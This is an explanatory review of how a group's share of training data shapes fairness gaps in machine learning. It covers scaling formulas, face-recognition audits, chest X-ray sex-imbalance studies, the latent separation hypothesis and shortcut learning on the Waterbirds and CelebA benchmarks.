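risk = σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total from all groups. The first term is the error that shrinks only with more examples from the group itself. The second shrinks with more examples from any group. The third, δ, is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents p and q determine how fast the first two terms shrink. If p is 0.5, four times as many examples from the group halve the first term. σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

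If a developer trains a separate model for each group, the other groups' data have no effect and τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero and only the total number of training examples matters.

In most cases, groups share part of the relationship between inputs and outcome, but not all of it. Suppose every group has the same slopes but its own starting level, as when an extra year of experience adds the same amount to everyone's pay but one group starts lower. Rolf and colleagues show that one part of the group's risk is then proportional to 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group, because only those examples can be used to estimate its starting level. Another part shrinks as the total number of examples, n, grows, because data from every group helps to estimate the slopes.

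Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.5, τ = 0 and δ = 0.05 for both groups, and one group supplies 5% of 10,000 examples. The small group then has 500 examples and a risk of 500^(−0.5) + 0.05, or about 0.095. The large group has 9,500 examples and a risk of about 0.060.

| Total examples | Risk, 5% group | Risk, 95% group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
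| 100,000 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

Each tenfold increase in training data divides the gap by √10, or about 3.2, even though the small group's share stays the same. The gap shrinks toward zero because δ is the same for both groups. If δ were 0.10 for the small group, because the inputs predicted its outcomes less well, the gap would never fall below 0.05.

### What share of the data should a small group have?

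A developer who can collect only 10,000 examples can still choose how many to take from each group. Rolf and colleagues show that matching each group's share of the training data to its share of the population usually does not minimize average risk in the population.

Write γ_g for a group's population share and α_g for its training share, so that n_g = α_g · n. The average risk in the population is the sum of γ_g times each group's risk. If p and q are the same for every group, the terms with τ and δ do not depend on the shares, so the developer only has to minimise the sum of

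γ_g · σ_g² · α_g^(−p)

over the groups, with the training shares adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving one example from one group to another must bring no benefit. A slightly larger share for group g reduces the sum at a rate of p · γ_g · σ_g² · α_g^(−(p+1)), so this quantity must be equal for all groups. Solving for the share gives

α_g proportional to (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

When σ is the same for all groups, the best training share is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)). For p = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. This gives 0.05^(2/3) = 0.136 for the 5% group and 0.95^(2/3) = 0.966 for the 95% group, so the small group should make up 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.966), or about 12%, of the training data.

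| Training share of the 5% group | Its risk | Risk of the other group | Gap | Average risk in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.0620 |
| 12% | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.0616 |
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.0641 |

When the small group has its proportional share of 5%, adding one example from it lowers the average risk more than four times as much as adding one from the large group, because the small group's risk is still falling steeply with each new example. Raising its share to 12% nearly halves the gap in risk between the groups and slightly lowers the average risk. Equal shares remove the gap but slightly raise the average risk. A developer therefore cannot defend a small group's low training share just by pointing out that the group adds little to the population's total error.

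The result depends on σ, because a group whose pattern is easier to learn needs fewer examples. In this case, the small group's best share would fall below 5% only if its σ² were less than about 23% of the other group's.

The calculation also leaves out the larger group's effect on a shared model. When a model is trained to minimize average loss, a group's share of the training data determines both how much the model can learn about that group and how much errors on that group count. In the slope example, raising group 1's share of the training data from 5% to 12% moves the slope from 1.05 to 1.12, which helps group 1 but raises the average error in the population from 0.0475 to 0.0524. Fallah and colleagues separate these two roles. A developer can collect extra examples of a group to learn its pattern and set the weight on its errors independently.

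Their sampling rule for linear models resembles that of Rolf and colleagues when the groups have similar patterns. It takes more examples from groups whose errors count for more and whose inputs vary more. If the patterns differ greatly and the developer does not already know how the inputs are distributed, they recommend collecting similar numbers from each group.

### How well does the formula fit real data?

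Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, dividing each into two groups:

- photographs of animals and vehicles, with the task of saying whether the subject moves by air or land
- skin lesions of patients under 55 and of older ones
- reviews of history and fantasy books
- online students with more and less education
- men and women in the Adult data

In a first set of experiments, researchers kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied each group's share, repeating each test ten times. The average loss was nearly flat over a wide middle range but rose sharply at some extremes, such as when animals made up less than 10% of the photographs or older patients less than 20% of the skin images. Within the flat range, each group's loss could still change considerably. Developers could therefore adjust the shares to help one group with little change in average accuracy,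 but they would miss these differences between groups if they checked only the average.

The researchers then also varied the total number of examples and fitted the formula, and the curves followed the main trends. For the photographs, only the group's own examples mattered, and p was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, close to the 0.5 in the example above. For the book reviews, the students and the census data, the total number of examples mattered more. Images of older patients' skin helped the model with younger patients, but images of younger patients' skin helped little with older ones.

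The individual parameters were much less reliable than the curves. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of σ was 0.62 with a standard error of 0.69. Removing the demographic inputs from the student data changed the less educated group's p from 0.14 to 1.0. The exponents also differed between groups (0.02 for women and 0.21 for men in the census data), although the rule for the best share assumes they are equal. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found similar curves so unstable on medical images and online comments that they used straight lines instead. They also found that the training share made no difference for some groups.

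Rolf and colleagues also used the formula to plan a dataset. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, chose the share of each genre that should minimise the worse-off genre's loss, and drew a new training set with those shares. On average over ten trials, this gave the worse-off genre a lower loss than proportional or equal shares did, without increasing the average loss.

The advice varied widely between trials, though. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000, where the best share in hindsight was about 7%. A pilot sample can guide a collection of similar size, but extrapolating to one eight times as large is close to guesswork.

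Adding examples can also make a group's predictions worse, which the formula implies never happens, whichever group the examples come from. In the skin data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. When that study was left out of training, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

A developer can reweight an existing dataset instead of changing each group's share of it. One method multiplies each group's losses by its population share divided by its training share. If half the population supplies 5% of the data, each of its examples gets a weight of ten. This corrects the balance between the groups but adds no information, so the model depends heavily on a few people. Rolf and colleagues also tried a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off. On the image data, both methods helped most when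 a group had a very small share, but less than better shares would have. The first method made little difference on the student and census data, and worsened predictions on the book reviews.

### A small dataset or a missing group?

*On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of having too little data separately from the effect of group shares in the training data that differ from those in the population. *Sample size bias* is the gap between groups at the current dataset size minus the gap with unlimited data. *Under-representation bias* is the gap with the current group shares minus the gap in a dataset of the same size whose shares match the population.

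In the earlier example with 10,000 records, the cause of the 0.034 gap depends on the small group's share of the population. If the group is 5% of the population, its share of the data is correct and the whole gap is sample size bias, which will shrink if the developer samples more people at random. If the group is half the population, a proportional sample of 10,000 would have no gap, so the whole gap is under-representation bias, and the developer can remove it without enlarging the dataset. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the training data alone.

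Both quantities can be negative, so poor data can make a model look fairer than good data would. Zhioua and colleagues altered standard datasets so that, for example, 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome. Models trained on small samples of these data had smaller gaps than models trained on large ones, by as much as 0.38. Models trained on few examples made little use of sex as an input, but they relied on it more as examples were added, and the gap grew. This effect almost disappeared when both groups had the same base rate.

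The same happened when the total stayed at 1,000 and one group was very rare. Extreme group shares hid the gap when the groups' base rates differed widely and created one when the base rates were equal.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the gap in false negatives on the Adult data shrank as the training set grew. But they used the original incomes and excluded sex from the model's inputs, while Zhioua and colleagues exaggerated the difference in base rates and included sex as an input. More data reduces the part of a gap that comes from variance, but it can also lead a model to learn a real correlation between group and outcome, which widens the gap in true positive rates.

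Zhioua and colleagues recommend comparing groups by accuracy or AUC when data are scarce, because gaps in these measures changed less with the training set's size and group shares. But a stable measure can still miss a large difference between groups. If 90% of men and 10% of women have a positive outcome, a model that predicts a positive outcome for every man and no woman is 90% accurate for both groups. The accuracy gap is zero, even though the model correctly identifies all of the positive men and none of the positive women.

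They also tested the obvious remedy for a missing group, which is to add more of its members to the training data. Using Dutch census data, they kept 100 men in the training set and increased the number of randomly chosen women from 2 to 100. The gap between men and women widened on every measure except AUC. It narrowed when they added only women with positive outcomes, but that method works by giving the model a higher rate of positive outcomes for women than the census recorded.

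## Does adding people from a missing group always help that group?

Audits of face analysis programs are the best-known evidence that software can fail people who may be scarce in its training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Their test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest grades "lighter" and the three darkest "darker".

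| Faces mislabelled, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. (The paper defines its error rate as the share of a program's verdicts that are wrong. But the four groups' figures, weighted by group size, average to the overall error, so they appear to be the share of each group's members whom the program mislabelled.)

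Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, because the portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately examined South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The South African sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but image quality did not explain the whole gap.

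Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data caused the errors. In two public collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. But those collections were not the companies' training data, and none of the three companies described theirs. The audit therefore cannot show whether a shortage of darker-skinned women in training caused the errors it found.

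Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively, and no lighter-skinned men.

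The gaps on the same portraits were now much smaller, so the earlier errors had not been inevitable. IBM and Microsoft implied that more varied training data had narrowed the gaps. But they did not publish the data, and they may also have changed their algorithms or tuned their programs to portraits like the test portraits, since the first paper contained enough information for anyone to rebuild the test.

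Gaps between groups in face analysis have since narrowed on some tasks and persisted on others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests companies' algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between groups were shrinking among the newest age-estimation programs. For algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person, NIST found in 2019 that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups remained in September 2026.

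When police use facial recognition, a false match can contribute to a wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that the algorithm used to search stored images was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article. Training data is only part of the problem. The inspectors also found investigators who did not know that a match is a lead to follow up, not evidence.

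### Changing the share of women in chest X-rays

Testing whether a group's share of the training data causes a gap requires changing that share while keeping everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), using a neural network that recognises 14 chest conditions on X-rays. They trained it on sets of 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were of women. The men's and women's images had the same number of cases of each condition, so changing the share of women did not change how common any disease was. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and confirmed the pattern with two other network designs and a second dataset.

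Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal shares. Yet a model trained on equal shares did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. This pattern fits the earlier scaling model's prediction that each further example of a group helps less. A quarter of this training set is about 12,000 images, so a group can lose accuracy even when the training set includes thousands of images of it.

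Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two datasets, NIH and CheXpert. They worried that a few patients dominated the earlier results, because one person could have up to 184 images. They also distrusted the labels, which a program had extracted from doctors' reports. Such programs could label "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the previous X-ray had shown a disease.

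| | Larrazabal and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per patient | All available | One, showing a disease if possible |
| Disease rates in men and women | Made equal | Left as they were in the data |
| Share of women in training | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Models | One for all 14 conditions | A separate one for each condition |

Weng and colleagues found that each sex's share of the training images affected how well the models worked for that sex, strongly for some diseases. But it often did not determine which sex got the better predictions. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models trained and tested on NIH images did better on men than on women even when every training image showed a woman. On CheXpert, the models did better on women.

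These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the two teams emphasised different comparisons. Suppose that switching a model's training data from only men to only women raises its AUC for women from 0.78 to 0.82 and lowers its AUC for men from 0.88 to 0.85. The switch helps women, as Larrazabal and colleagues would expect, but women still get worse predictions than men, so women's share of the training data cannot be the only cause of the gap. Alloula and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues for cases in which adding images of women did not help women. That may be true of particular diseases, but it is not the overall result of Weng and colleagues' study.

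Anatomy is another possible cause of the gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that the shadow of the breast can hide signs of lung disease from human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Predictions became slightly worse for both sexes, but the gap remained. If anatomy were the main cause, the gap for a given disease should also have favoured the same sex in both datasets.

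They then tested each dataset's pneumothorax models on the other dataset. The gap between men and women was large only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the model was trained on. Something about the NIH images or labels therefore caused the gap, and adding women to the training set would not fix that. For instance, wrong labels in the test set make a model look worse for a group even if its predictions are right.

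Another possible cause is visible treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in both datasets, models were more likely to report no collapsed lung in patients without a drain. If a larger share of men than women with collapsed lungs had drains in one hospital's images, a model would find a larger share of the men's cases there. Weng and colleagues did not identify the cause.

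The size of the effect also depends on the disease. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, trained models to detect COVID-19 on data with 11 ratios of women to men. The ratio had only a slight effect. Training on a single age range had a more consistent but still small effect. But all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a separate collection, so the models may have learned partly to recognise where an image came from. Such a model could work equally well for both sexes without having learned what the disease looks like in either.

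### Kidneys and brains

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, studied models that trace the outlines of organs on CT scans. From each of two public datasets they made an all-male and an all-female training set of the same size, and tested each resulting model on both sexes. They used the Dice score, which measures how closely the model's outline matches a reference outline:

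Dice = 2 · (volume inside both outlines) / (sum of the two volumes)

In the TotalSegmentator dataset, the score for men's kidneys (where 1 is a perfect match) was about 6% lower when the model had trained on women instead of men, as one would expect if missing groups get worse results. But in the AMOS dataset, the score for women's left kidneys was about 1% higher when the model had trained only on men.

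Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the training set matters more than whether it comes from the patient's own group. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres among men and 69 among women, so a model trained on men learned from a wider range of kidney sizes. This explanation is plausible, but variety and accuracy were more clearly linked in TotalSegmentator than in AMOS, the dataset where the women's result occurred. The researchers also made 32 comparisons by sex, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance.

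The researchers compared only all-male with all-female training sets, so their result does not show that women can safely be left out. A mixed set might have served women best, since in Larrazabal and colleagues' study a mixed set did about as well as any other.

Equal numbers do not guarantee equal results either. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, trained a network on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men with matching ages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people classified correctly, was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. The model detected Alzheimer’s in 83.8% of the women who had it and 71.1% of the men who had it.

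Judging by most of the memory and dementia tests, the men were no less severely ill than the women. Klingenberg and colleagues offer two other explanations. Men's brains may tolerate more damage before symptoms appear, so the scans of healthy men would look more like those of patients. The disease may also take more varied forms in men, so a model would learn less about them from the same number of examples.

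If variety is the problem, men might need more than half of the training data. The researchers could not test this, because they had only about 800 training scans and accuracy fell sharply when they halved the dataset. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because they trained their 50 models on overlapping samples of the same few hundred people, and each test set included only about nine men with Alzheimer's disease.

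### When does a group's training share matter?

Ceccon and colleagues likewise found that removing a group from the training data often changed little. Alloula and colleagues set out to explain why the training share matters for some groups and hardly at all for others. They used four datasets:

- handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the task of telling odd from even
- chest X-rays, with the task of detecting fluid around the lungs
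- images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign
- online comments, with the task of recognising toxic ones

They first trained a base model on a random part of each dataset, then continued training it on new examples, a step called fine-tuning. For each pair of groups, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They tested each share in nine runs, combining three base models with three random divisions of the data.

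They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy as its share rose. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that the group's balanced accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

| Data | Groups | Whole model fine-tuned | Only the last layer fine-tuned |
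|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Front and side views | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin images | Women and men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images | Different sources of images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |

The share of women therefore made almost no difference in one medical task but a clear difference in another. For comparison, dividing the skin images at random gave a slope of −1.0 points, so effects of about that size may be noise.

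A share of 0% was also less extreme here than in the earlier experiments, because the base model had already trained on a random sample that included both groups. In the chest X-ray data, that sample contained more than 33,000 images, about half of them of women. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch on the different shares, the slopes for the models' loss were roughly ten times as steep as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. The base model's earlier training probably explains some of the contrast with the results of Larrazabal and colleagues, whose all-male training sets included only X-rays of men.

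Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others from a larger share. A group might benefit more if it was rare in the base model's training data, if the base model performed badly on it, or if one outcome was much more common than the other in that group. None of these predicted the benefit consistently across the three real datasets. In the online comments, the benefit was closely related to the base model's accuracy on a group (a correlation of 0.93 with the slope of the loss) and to the imbalance between outcomes (−0.95). But in the skin images, all three correlations were close to zero, though there were only ten groups to compare.

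### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation based on what happens inside the model. A neural network converts each input, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called a *representation*, and its last layer uses that list to make the prediction. If sick women have similar representations to sick men, and healthy women to healthy men, then a last layer that has learned to separate sick men from healthy men will also work for women. If the representations of the two sexes differ, what the layer learns from men may not apply to women.

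According to the *latent separation hypothesis*, a group's share of the training data matters more when the model's latent space (its space of representations) separates that group from other people with the same outcome.

The coloured digits provide a simple test. A model that tells odd digits from even ones needs to recognise the shapes of particular digits, but it doesn't need colour. Its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when their share of the training data approached zero, while accuracy on red or green digits stayed about the same. The researchers had given all these groups the same size, base rate and initial accuracy, so none of the three common explanations accounts for the difference.

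To measure separation, they use the *total variation distance*. Take any set S of possible representations, and compare the probability that a member of each group falls in it. Among people with the same outcome, the distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets:

TV = max over S of |P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 1) − P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 0)|

Z is the representation. The distance is 0 if the groups have identical representations and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

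### What the theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues prove a limit on how much the training share can matter. Take two models that use the same representations and differ only in their last layers, which have trained on data with different group shares. Suppose the total variation distance between the groups is at most ε for each outcome. Then, for each group a,

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

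Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) are the two models' balanced accuracies on the group, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their balanced accuracies on everyone.

The proof has three steps:

1. Each last layer divides the space of representations into a region where it predicts a positive outcome and a region where it predicts a negative one. A model's accuracy on sick women, for example, is the probability that a sick woman's representation falls in the positive region.
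2. Sick people as a whole are a mixture of sick women and sick men. Since the two groups' probabilities for any region differ by at most ε, each group's probability also differs from the overall one by at most ε. Each model's accuracy on a group is therefore within ε of its accuracy on everyone.
3. Going from the first model's accuracy on the group to its accuracy on everyone adds at most ε. Going from the first model's overall accuracy to the second's adds |Acc₁ − Acc₂|. Returning from there to the second model's accuracy on the group adds at most another ε.

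If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01, changing the shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most 0.05. In the experiments, overall accuracy hardly changed with the shares, so the separation term made up most of the limit.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much the training share matters. The bound is small when the groups are barely separated, but the effect can be small even when they are strongly separated. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 1 for sick people and −1 for healthy people in group 0, and 3 and −3 in group 1. The groups do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. With ε = 1, the theorem allows a change of 200 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Yet a last layer trained on either group alone could put its threshold at zero and classify everyone correctly.

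The bound was similarly uninformative for the skin images. Even a random split of the data appeared to have a distance above 0.25, probably because the test set held only 1,000 images. The theorem therefore allowed changes of more than 50 points, while the largest average slope with only the last layer fine-tuned was 2 points.

A small measured distance isn't a guarantee either, because the true distance can be larger. Alloula and colleagues estimate the distance for each number in the representation separately and then average the results, which misses any difference between two groups in how the numbers combine.

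### How well does separation predict the benefit?

The claim that more separated groups benefit more from a larger share therefore rests on experiments, not on the theorem. In all three real datasets, the loss of groups with more separated representations generally depended more on their share. The relationship also held when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and each dataset had between five and eleven pairs of groups.

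They also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity. While training a base model on chest X-rays, they penalized it for keeping the representations of front and side views apart. Across five pairs of groups, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average change in accuracy between shares fell from 1 point to zero.

This supports the hypothesis, but overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed information that the model needed. The result also shows the limits of the theorem, because the groups' shares no longer mattered even though the groups were still strongly separated, at a distance of 0.87.

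### Deciding whose data to collect

Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers measure how far apart groups are in an existing model before they pay for new data. If two groups are far apart, developers should prioritize balanced data on them. Otherwise, they may do better to spend the money on more or better data in general.

They tried this advice on two large models that other researchers had trained on more than a million images. The measurements suggested that the type of X-ray procedure and the view would matter more than patients' sex or race. Balancing the fine-tuning data by procedure or view raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The researchers do not recommend exact shares, such as 35% women and 65% men, because noise and differences between samples would make them unreliable.

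The advice concerns how to divide a dataset of fixed size. In these experiments, as in those of Larrazabal, Weng and Čevora and their colleagues, each woman added to the training data replaced a man. A developer may instead be able to recruit more women without removing any men, a case that Alloula and colleagues leave to future work.

They warn that others could use their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. For example, a result for white and non-white patients doesn't show what is true of any single group within "non-white". They advise developers to report how uncertain the measurements are, confirm them in several experiments and ask experts in the field whether the conclusion makes sense.

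The method also needs data on the people who may be missing. To measure the distance between two groups, a developer needs examples of people with and without the disease from both groups, and a record of each person's group. Estimates from small samples tend to overstate the distance, which would at least favour collecting more data. But if a group is entirely absent, the developer cannot measure the distance, and so cannot conclude that the group's absence is harmless.

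## Why does a model rely on group membership when it predicts the outcome?

Training that minimises average loss favours any input that lowers the mean error on the training examples, whether it is a symptom of a disease or a fact about patients that is only correlated with the disease in those records. If the men in the data are ill more often than the women, being male is evidence of illness, and a model that uses it makes fewer mistakes in training. This can happen even when both groups are large and every record is correct.

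A shortcut is a cue that predicts the target in the training data but is not part of the task itself, and may not predict the target elsewhere. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains, rulers and scanner model among the known examples. Group membership can also be a shortcut.

### A disease that is more common among men

Suppose the training data describe 500 sick and 500 healthy people. Men make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The model has two inputs, the patient's sex and a sign of the disease, such as a shadow on an X-ray. In both sexes, 80% of sick people have the sign and 80% of healthy people do not.

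| Patients | Sick | Healthy | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the sign | 360 | 10 | Sick |
| Men without the sign | 90 | 40 | Sick |
| Women with the sign | 40 | 90 | Healthy |
| Women without the sign | 10 | 360 | Healthy |

The cues conflict for men without the sign and women with it. Being male multiplies the odds of disease by 9, because 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy are men. Lacking the sign divides the odds by 4, because 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy lack it. Sex therefore outweighs the sign by 9 to 4, the same ratio as 90 to 40 in the table.

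The best classifier labels every man sick and every woman healthy, regardless of the sign. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, whereas a classifier using only the sign would be right about 800. But it misses all 50 sick women and flags all 50 healthy men, and the accuracy gap again does not show this. Collecting more records in the same proportions would not change the result.

Now suppose that men make up 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Being male then multiplies the odds of disease by only 2.33, while the sign multiplies them by 4. Sex therefore never changes the decision, and the model finds 80% of the sick in both groups. So a correlation between group and outcome doesn't always create a gap. In this example it does only when sex predicts the disease better than the sign does. A better sign would also remove the gap in the 90% case, because a sign that was right 95% of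 the time would multiply the odds by 19, which is enough to outweigh sex.

Whether group membership changes the decision also depends on the cut-off. In the 70% case, a man without the sign has a 37% risk of disease and a woman without it has a 10% risk. With a cut-off of 50%, the model classifies both as healthy. But a clinic that calls in everyone with a risk above 20% would call in all the men and only the women with the sign. It would miss a fifth of the sick women and none of the sick men.

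### Do trained networks behave this way?

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested neural networks on two image collections that became standard benchmarks for shortcuts. They made the first, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. About 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and about 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. For the second, CelebA, the networks had to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

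Each benchmark has four groups, one for each combination of the target and the misleading cue. Researchers compare a model's average accuracy with its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

| Average-loss training, 2019 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |

On CelebA, models are usually least accurate on blond men. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports training counts that may explain this. 98% of the men are not blond, so a model that answers "dark" for every man is almost always right. Being female is weak evidence about hair colour, since 24% of the women are blond.

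The disease example does not fully explain these failures, because a bird is visible in every picture and a network could do well without the background. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group, and failed only on new images. A large network can memorize a few dozen exceptions without learning anything that applies to other pictures.

When Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty to stop the network from fitting every image, the trade-off also appeared in training. Average training accuracy on Waterbirds was still 97.6%, but accuracy on the worst group of training images fell to 35.7%. The network lost accuracy on a small group that contributed little to the average loss, as the best classifier does with the sick women.

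The 2019 figures describe ordinary training, and newer methods do much better. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA with a method designed to resist shortcuts. Using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. In 16 of 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse on CelebA's worst group.

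*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises such benchmarks for covering narrow tasks in which researchers know the misleading cue in advance. The benchmarks are also of little use for studying harm, because Waterbirds contains no people and a mistake about hair colour rarely matters.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to detect narrowed leg arteries in photoacoustic scans of the calf, which are made by sending light into tissue and recording the sound that comes back. Each training set contained 48 people, half of them women and half of them sick. The researchers changed only how the disease was divided between the sexes, from equal numbers of sick men and women to a set in which all the sick were men and all the healthy were women. Larrazabal and colleagues had instead changed the share of women in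 sets of chest X-rays while keeping disease rates equal.

A model trained on balanced data performed about equally well on every test set. The model trained on the most skewed data had an AUC 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on a test set with the same skew. The sex gap in underdiagnosis, which the researchers measured from the ratio of missed cases to false alarms, generally grew as the training data became more skewed.

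The odds calculation predicts the direction of these results, but their size is uncertain. Each test set for the AUC comparison contained only 24 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the balanced model's AUC ran from 0.60 to 0.94. The most extreme training set is also a special case because sex and disease coincide perfectly in it, so nothing in the data indicates which of them the model should predict.

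### When predictions are more skewed than the data

In the 90% example, men are 90% of the sick people but 100% of the people the model predicts are sick. Predictions that are more skewed than the data they come from are a form of *bias amplification*, which researchers commonly trace to 2017 work by Zhao and colleagues.

The cut-off produces the extra skew here. The model's probabilities can be accurate, with an average risk of 90% for men and 10% for women, but a rule that labels everyone with a risk above one half "sick" turns the 90% into 100%. In the 70% example, by contrast, men make up only 62% of the people the model predicts are sick, so its predictions are less skewed than the data. Whether a model amplifies the skew depends on how strong the group cue is compared with the other evidence.

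Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for a different quantity. They compare the gap in error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under two separate models:

amplification = (gap with a shared model) / (gap with separate models)

If separate models for two groups have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and a shared model has errors of 0.08 and 0.14, the gap between the groups grows from 0.02 to 0.06. The ratio of the new gap to the old one is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

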